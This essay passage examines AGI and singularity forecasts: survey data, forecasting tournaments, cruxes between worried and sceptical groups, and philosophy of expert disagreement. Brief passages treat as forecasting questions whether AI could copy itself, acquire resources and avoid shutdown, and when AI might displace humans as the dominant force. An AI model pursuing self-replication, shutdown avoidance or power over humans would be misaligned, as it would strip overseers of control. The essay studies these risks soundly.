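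The rule may look true because of how people collect examples. Suppose a hundred scientists each declare a different thing impossible, and ninety are right. A century later, engineers have built the other ten. Historians write about the ten scientists who were wrong, but nothing has happened to remind anyone of the ninety who were right, so a collector finds only the wrong claims. Claims that something is possible benefit from how people count them, because those that come true are counted as successes and the rest are treated as late rather than wrong. Albright's panel had a "Not Yet" rating for such claims.

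The same kind of selection skews the record of optimistic predictions about AI. Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, and many of their colleagues expected a longer wait. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer predictions in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser observes that writers list prescient forecasts or failed ones depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Forecasters can't use such lists to estimate how often people like Simon or Rutherford are wrong.

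### Undated claims

One success refutes the claim that machines will never do something. Delay cannot refute the claim that they will do it eventually, or that the singularity is inevitable, unless the claim includes a date, because it could still come true in a later year. For the same reason, sceptics who say "never" can be proved wrong but never proved right. Anyone who simply counts refuted claims will therefore find more that said "never" than "eventually", even if both sides judge equally well.

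A fairer comparison uses predictions with dates. "Human-level AI by 1985" and "no human-level AI by 1985" are equally open to being proved wrong, and the sceptics were right about that date and about similar predictions that fell due in the twentieth century. They have done much worse in recent predictions about particular tasks. Modis, who argues for limits on different grounds, was also wrong when he predicted a specific ceiling for American internet use.

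Delay is still some evidence against a prediction with no date. A machine's success refutes only the claim that machines couldn't do that particular thing, so a program that wins at Go doesn't refute the claim that machines will never have general intelligence. A sceptic who never says what would count as general intelligence is as hard to refute as an optimist who never gives a year. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is three years away, and Vinge's date of 2030 is four. Aaronson's guess could be proved wrong in any year, but probably nobody now alive will see it confirmed.

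## What do experts and forecasters say, and do they converge when they argue?

Most experts and skilled forecasters surveyed since 2022 expect human-level AI this century. They disagree by decades about when it will come, and some disagree by centuries about when it might take charge of the world. Surveys include people who would never publish a date, unlike collections of famous predictions. When researchers asked people with opposite views to argue for weeks or months, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

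### Whether AGI will come, and when

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict things, surveys a large panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which includes 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics.

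In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The definition was demanding. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Asked when this would happen, supposing that it did, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

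Asking two questions helps separate the inevitability claim from the difficulty claim. Two people might both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, but for different reasons. One is certain that it will arrive this century but thinks it will probably take until after 2050. The other sees a 50% chance that some obstacle will delay it past 2100, and an 80% chance that it will arrive by 2050 if there is no such obstacle, which also gives 40% (0.5 × 0.8). A survey that asked only about 2050 couldn't distinguish them. On the institute's questions, the first would answer 100% and give a late date, while the second would answer 50% and give an early one.

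The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. If we treat the medians as one person's answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century covers both "after 2100" and "never", so the median expert gives the impossibility claim at most a 20% chance.

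The panellists were forecasting a vote, which could come years after the machine is built if people raise their standards as machines improve. They also answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and the other mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Another question, closer to the singularity itself, used the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. These are about half the chances they gave AGI by around the same date, so many of them seem to think AGI could arrive without changing everything at once.

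These opinions change slowly. The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and the expected level had since risen by only 0.20 among experts who answered both times, and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys, whose predictions about particular tasks proved so uneven, also forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that their combined forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Their forecast for the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, didn't reach 50% until 2116.

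The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers put full automation 122 years away.

| Year of survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

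These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. But the question is about what machines could do, not what employers will have adopted, so the gap seems to come mainly from the wording. Perhaps people think of things computers already do when they read "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

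Wording therefore changed the forecast by 69 years, while the date for "every task" changed by only 13 years between surveys taken a year apart. The 13-year change is still informative because the question stayed the same and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But 2047 is only a rough estimate, since Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

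Definitions also help explain why forecasting websites give earlier dates. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting websites need checkable criteria, which usually describe something narrower and easier to achieve than AGI in the full sense.

### Who answered, and which question?

One survey result seems to favour the sceptics. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The survey was part of a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the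 respondents worked at universities and 53% were in North America.

TechSpot probably misread the percentage. The report had 17 themes, and respondents chose which ones to answer questions about. For example, only 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is a share of the people who chose the AGI theme, who may have had stronger views on it than the other respondents.

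The question was also only about current methods, and someone who thinks they won't be enough might expect the missing idea next year or next century. The result therefore supports the version of the difficulty claim in which ideas are missing, but it provides no date and barely supports the impossibility claim.

Who chooses to reply can also bias a survey. In 2016, only 21% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied. If half of all AI researchers expected AGI by 2060 and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up two-thirds of the replies. People may also go into AI research because they think the field has great potential, which would bias even a survey that everyone answered.

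Which profession is surveyed seems to matter less. In the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 were statistically significant, when about 20 would have been by chance. The large disagreements were between people in the same profession, so a survey of economists alone would probably have produced much the same medians. We can't infer from this what the people who declined to join the panel would have forecast.

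The panel has also had problems with wording. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario, but the institute reported this as experts seeing a 23% chance of it.

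Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80% or 90%. Similarly, a panellist might see a 51% chance of an unmistakable singularity by 2030 and a 49% chance of no progress at all. They could answer 51%, the average share of votes that "rapid" would get across the two outcomes, or 100%, its share in the more likely one. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its description. In its 2026 question about AGI, it avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

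The critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the panel's researchers replied that they could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" one. That is a fair reading of the question, but calling this scenario "slow" may still have led some panellists to think that faster progress was normal.

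### Four months of argument

A survey records what people think before anyone has challenged them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what would happen if people had to defend their views. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October and brought together 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages, refining their own forecasts and working in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments. Because it couldn't score the long-range answers until 2100, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

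Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and forecasters did not materially change each other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. They think it is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon show whether they were wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

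The tournament asked about AI's arrival as well as its dangers. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports forecasters' median probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, though only five experts answered.

Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another, but it didn't bring them and the AI experts together. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates on this question fell by 42%. The spread among the AI experts roughly tripled, but there were only five of them, so one change of mind could have caused that. On a related question about the date of "advanced AI", which nine AI experts answered, the superforecasters' spread fell by 38% and the experts' rose by 35%.

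Superforecasters' estimates also vary with the wording of the question. After the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median was 13%, although those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the same survey they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The 2100 figure should be at least as high, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Hadshar says the forecasters' views appear inconsistent.

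### What happened next

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored the 38 questions whose answers are known. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI actually achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
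| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they count for little more than one or two independent tests.

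The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

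The newer panel has also underestimated AI. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the score meant solving five of fifteen problems, so luck may have helped.

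A more important case concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve one by 2040. AI did so in 2026. People who gave 60% weren't necessarily wrong, since an event can come early. But the forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less. The first group gave the outcome at least 2.7 times the probability that the second did, so the result is evidence in favour of the first group's forecasts.

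### Agreement about AI, disagreement about catastrophe

Perhaps people in the tournament failed to agree because they hadn't argued enough. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too many other questions to answer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a test of this idea from April and May 2023. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

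At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion didn't cause all of this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

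These figures show how far people disagree about the danger of AI. They aren't evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive, because the groups agreed on that. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also shows why the two questions need separate answers, since an expert who was certain of rapid AI progress could still think catastrophe unlikely. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

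Several groups have estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2100, and their answers are fairly close. For comparison, Hadshar quotes a forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, which the table includes. The 40% figures for 2026 come from multiplying the panel's two answers.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% | 74.8% |
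| Five AI experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a very demanding Turing test | 63% | 81% |
| Sceptics about AI risk, 2023 | AI beats humans in over 95% of relevant domains | – | 90% |
| People worried about AI risk, 2023 | AI beats humans in over 95% of relevant domains | – | 88% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | About 40% | 80% |
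| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Just over 40% | 80% |

The estimates for 2100 all lie between about 75% and 90%, whereas those for 2050 range from about 20% to over 60%. So these groups largely agree that human-level AI will probably come this century, but not on how hard it will be to build. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the seven rows were independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran every study except Samotsvety's, and superforecasters are a small group with shared training and methods. Nobody can yet score any group's forecast for 2100.

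The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about an event closer to the singularity. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the sceptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, but to take centuries more to displace them in this way. Some argued that AI would also need physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

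### Why do good cruxes close so little of the gap?

A crux is a factual question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree. Participants in the 2023 project looked for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

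The arithmetic of belief explains part of this. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates someone would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In an example from the study, a worried person who puts catastrophe at 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

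0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same holds for the person they disagree with. If the two agree on how likely a yes is, and neither answer would change which of them has the higher estimate, the average gap after the answer is exactly as large as the gap before it. So if one answer narrows the gap, the other must widen it. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely a yes is, or if one answer would change which of them has the higher estimate.

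A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a more promising crux, on a question closer to the intelligence explosion. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap.

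But the gap would probably widen if AI failed the test. Suppose both groups give AI a one in four chance of passing, and treat each median as one person's belief. After a failure, the superforecasters would have to fall to about 4.7% while the experts would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow from 12 points to 15. The evidence so far points towards failure, since human researchers rejected the work of the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also falls short of a tripling, though it is based on a different measure.

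Oddly, the experts' median forecast barely changed when they imagined such an impressive result. Some may already have expected it. But with only eight people, the median can also stay the same while individuals change their minds, and METR describes the study as only suggestive. Both groups thought they would learn little from a simpler test of day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

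The disagreement about how rapid progress would affect society was much harder to reduce. The experts gave a median probability of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even on the assumption that AI progress became ten times as fast.

### What would change minds about arrival?

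Most of these cruxes concern danger or a speed-up in research. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes for forecasts of AGI: whether current methods are enough, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how fast it improves after reaching human level.

The date people give for AGI depends largely on how far they think current methods can go. Those who think larger versions of today's systems will suffice tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think a few specific innovations are missing tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. Sarma and colleagues think the best test will be training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides already expect such models to score higher on familiar benchmarks, so the test is whether they also improve on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning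 and long, multi-step tasks. If they do, people who think an idea is missing should move their dates earlier, and if the models remain brittle, people who trust in scale should move theirs later.

Training data offers another test. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. If progress then continues at the same pace using data that AI systems generate themselves, one of the main arguments for a plateau will have failed.

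The mathematical proofs of 2026 count as success on unfamiliar problems, but only in one field. The most pessimistic view is that current systems can't even invent the methods that would replace them. The poor results in Epoch AI's October test give that view some support. A model that invented a better method than people had found would be strong evidence against it.

The crux about the economy is harder to settle, because both sides can explain the same facts. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did worse on tasks beyond them. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had hardly affected the labour market by early 2024. People who expect slow change see this as confirmation, while those who expect fast change reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, and that a far more capable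 AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Several years of AGI with little effect on the economy would be strong evidence against fast change. Settling this crux would help us predict how soon most people would notice AGI, but not whether it will be built.

The last crux, how fast AI would improve beyond human level, matters most for the singularity. Some expect a steady acceleration over years, with plenty of warning. Others expect a feedback loop inside one company that compresses years of progress into weeks or months. A third group thinks shortages of hardware, data or ideas could put a decade or more between AI that does all AI research and superintelligence.

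Sarma and colleagues would track how much AI research is automated, but they warn that this measures effort, not results. If ideas are getting harder to find, companies might have to automate ever more research to maintain the current pace. If progress stays steady as automation rises, people who expect an explosion should become less confident, and if progress speeds up, people who expect bottlenecks should become less confident. The companies hold nearly all the data that would decide between these views, and Sarma and colleagues propose that the companies share it with regulators or an independent body.

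## Whose judgement should count when experts contradict each other?

Someone who can't settle these cruxes has to decide whose opinion to trust. The usual signs of a reliable expert help less with the singularity than with most questions, because they don't clearly favour either camp, and the best one, a record of success, doesn't exist yet. An outsider should therefore usually give both camps some weight. The main exceptions are points where one argument contains an error that people on both sides can recognise.

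### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) describes a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust that opinion enough to judge between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

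Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can watch how a debate goes. Suppose Lee rebuts every point Park makes, while Park never rebuts any of Lee's. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that Lee knows more, though he warns that quick, polished answers may only show practice. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled at debating, and he thinks disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. Both sides also seem to have good replies about the singularity. Kurzweil and Modis have answered each other, and Chalmers has answered his critics, so the debate as a whole gives novices little reason to favour either side.

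Agreement among other experts counts against the impossibility claim, since the median expert on the 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because their forecast dates are decades apart. Goldman also denies that the larger group always deserves more trust. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't want a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders' opinions.

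Credentials are almost no help in deciding whose judgement should count. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The award recognised their work on neural networks, not their ability to predict what such networks would eventually do. Hinton and Bengio take superintelligence seriously enough to want it prohibited, while LeCun doubts that language models can reach even human level.

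Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named. By checking enough predictions like this, a novice can identify real experts, who can then vouch for others. But no one has yet correctly predicted the arrival of AGI, so novices can't identify the first experts this way. Forecasters have records on nearer and narrower questions, but success there may not carry over to AGI. The remaining evidence is the experts' interests and biases, which affect both camps.

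Levy objects more generally to Goldman's list. He agrees that people use these kinds of evidence, but thinks they can't use them well without some expertise in the field. In practice, he argues, people extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who already trusts AI companies will probably find their staff well qualified, while someone who distrusts them will notice their financial interests. Levy seems right about this, but a few checks need little expertise, such as whether a predicted date has passed or whether someone has admitted a mistake.

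### Should equals split the difference?

Philosophers have also asked what two equally good judges should do when they disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the "equal weight view". Suppose you and a friend are about to watch a horse race, and you consider yourselves equally good at judging finishes. After the race, you think Horse A won and your friend is just as sure it was Horse B. On this view, you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right.

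He argues that anything else would let you rate your own judgement above your friend's for no reason. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, you would be more than 99.9% sure that you had been right more often than your friend, and were therefore the better judge, without having learned who won any of the races.

You can give a peer's judgement equal weight and still sometimes keep your own answer. In an example Elga takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you and a friend work out your shares of a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as absurd, your friend had probably made the mistake. You can therefore stick with $28.

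Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that everyone responds imperfectly to incomplete evidence, and that being rational includes allowing for this. Christensen concludes that we should often be much less confident when other competent people disagree with us.

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence for a hypothesis, and one gives it a credence of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, as if they had made equally large mistakes. The view also lets two people confirm each other's errors. If the evidence supports only 0.3 but one person says 0.7 and the other 0.9, under it they should settle on 0.8 and consider themselves reasonable.

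On Kelly's "total evidence view", how confident someone should be depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it, so even people who are right can't ignore everyone else. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof, shows it to several colleagues separately and hears from each that it is unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because even good reasoners make mistakes they can't see.

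The main difficulty with Kelly's view is that people who have misread the evidence often feel as sure as people who have read it correctly. People can't follow the advice to stay closer to the better-supported answer if they don't know which answer that is. Kelly accepts that both groups may feel equally sure, but denies that they are equally justified. He is probably right, but this is little help to two forecasters who each believe the other has misread the evidence.

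The equal weight view has a different problem, because it seems to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion. Elga replies that opponents in deep disputes rarely count each other as equals. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and medical ethics. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she doesn't consider Beth as reliable as herself on abortion. The two camps in the AI dispute likewise disagree about whether benchmarks measure intelligence, whether trends will continue and what counts as a new idea, so each has reasons to think the other less reliable. Elga's reply means that people needn't give up almost all their controversial opinions, but also that the equal weight view often won't bring opponents like these closer to agreement.

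The equal weight view also faces a problem when people disagree about the view itself. Weatherson points out that many able philosophers reject it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga accepts that such views can give incoherent advice in this case, and exempts disagreement about disagreement from the rule. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he is less confident of his own view because excellent philosophers reject it, but suspects he is still more confident than the view allows.

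The two views have similar implications for an outsider. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people chose 0.2 and 0.8 can reasonably choose 0.5. He also thinks that as more competent people judge a question independently, their opinions eventually outweigh the original evidence. The two views differ mainly for people who have studied the evidence themselves. In this dispute, the experts often don't have the same evidence, because staff at AI companies have seen results that outside critics have not.

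### Why don't rational people always agree?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's probability estimates for an event must be equal if three conditions hold, even if they have seen different evidence and never show it to each other. First, they must have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any evidence. Second, both must revise their estimates exactly as probability theory requires. Third, their current estimates must be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

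The theorem works because an honest estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it. Suppose two people both start with a 50% credence in AGI by 2040. One sees evidence that moves her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The other sees independent evidence that moves him to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. When they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and multiply the odds:

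4 × ½ = 2

Both should now have odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, which is higher than the average of their earlier estimates, about 57%.

Real disputants don't meet these conditions. For example, the worried participants and the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration began with different assumptions. People also don't follow probability theory exactly, as the superforecasters' inconsistent answers about economic growth show, and they can't be sure that an opponent is honest and careful, or that the opponent thinks the same of them. So it isn't surprising that weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

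When disagreement persists, at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed, but the theorem can't be used to determine which side is at fault. Each side can accuse the other of irrationality, so it is more useful to compare their starting assumptions, which people can at least state and argue about.

### A hundred people with one argument

Agreement among experts can be much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose each of ten experts is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If they judge independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them repeat what the tenth believes, it multiplies the odds by only two.

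Goldman shows that opinions can be worthless as extra evidence even without such slavish copying. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H, and then Y agrees. The value of Y's agreement depends on the ratio

P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is false)

If expert Y accepts expert X's opinions 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. It adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning.

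People who forecast AGI often influence one another. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Abram and Tsvi, Abram says that his views have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. After talking to some colleagues he expects superintelligence in decades, and after talking to others he expects it within ten years. Other forecasters are probably swayed in the same way, though few admit it so frankly. A survey that counted Abram and the last person he spoke to as separate opinions would count much the same reasoning twice.

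If a hundred people independently confirm that AI capabilities have followed a trend, we can be confident that they have. But if trends of that kind continue only 70% of the time, and we have no other evidence, we shouldn't be more than 70% confident that this one will. Checking one argument a hundred times is useful, but much less valuable than having many different arguments.

In both camps, evidence that seems independent can come from the same source. Fisher and Severini point out that in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date and relied on surveys of experts instead. They suspect that many of those experts had themselves absorbed ideas from Vinge and Kurzweil, in which case the surveys weren't a separate source. On the other side, many arguments that progress will slow rely on the same study by Bloom and colleagues of how research productivity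 falls. If that study is a poor guide to AI research, all of those arguments are weaker.

Levy warns that outsiders can't easily tell when experts depend on one another too much, because scientists have to rely on colleagues' results and a reasonable amount of reliance in one field may be excessive in another. But an outsider can still ask each expert for their main reason. Agreement among twenty experts should count for much less if they all give the same reason than if they give twenty different ones.

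### Money, reputation and who joins the field

Interests can distort honest opinions as well as encourage lies. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' studies weren't necessarily wrong, since companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs. But a reader who knew nothing else would have been wise to take their favourable conclusions less seriously.

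AI companies have a similar interest in high expectations, because investors will pay more for a company that seems close to building AGI. Warnings may help these companies too. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of stressing the dangers so that regulation will protect them from new competitors. Andreessen makes money from AI, so his accusation also deserves some suspicion.

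Sceptics also have something to lose. A critic who has said for years that current methods will fail would be embarrassed to admit that they work. LeCun's company would benefit if investors came to share his doubts about language models. On the other side, safety organisations depend on donors who think powerful AI may come soon. These interests are a reason to give less weight to an expert's bare opinion, but not to reject an argument that others can check.

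Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. When Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, it passed up a chance to impress investors. A sceptic who says that models have improved faster than expected deserves similar credit.

Goldman thinks biases that affect a whole field are harder to detect than one person's financial interests, because the other experts a novice might consult have the same biases. Some believers in the singularity go into AI research, and people who think it is nonsense rarely spend years writing about it. Surveys can make this selection worse. Fisher and Severini note that one survey Bostrom helped to run had a response rate of 31%, and that about 68% of those who replied came from conferences the survey's creators had organised.

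But selection can also favour the sceptics. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of AI researchers in universities and industry were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook. Fisher and Severini describe a lasting reluctance among academics to discuss such long-range questions. If young researchers thought talk of AGI would harm their careers, some believers would have kept quiet or left. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so a forecaster can't correct for them just by shifting each camp's dates a few years.

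### Who is an expert on the singularity?

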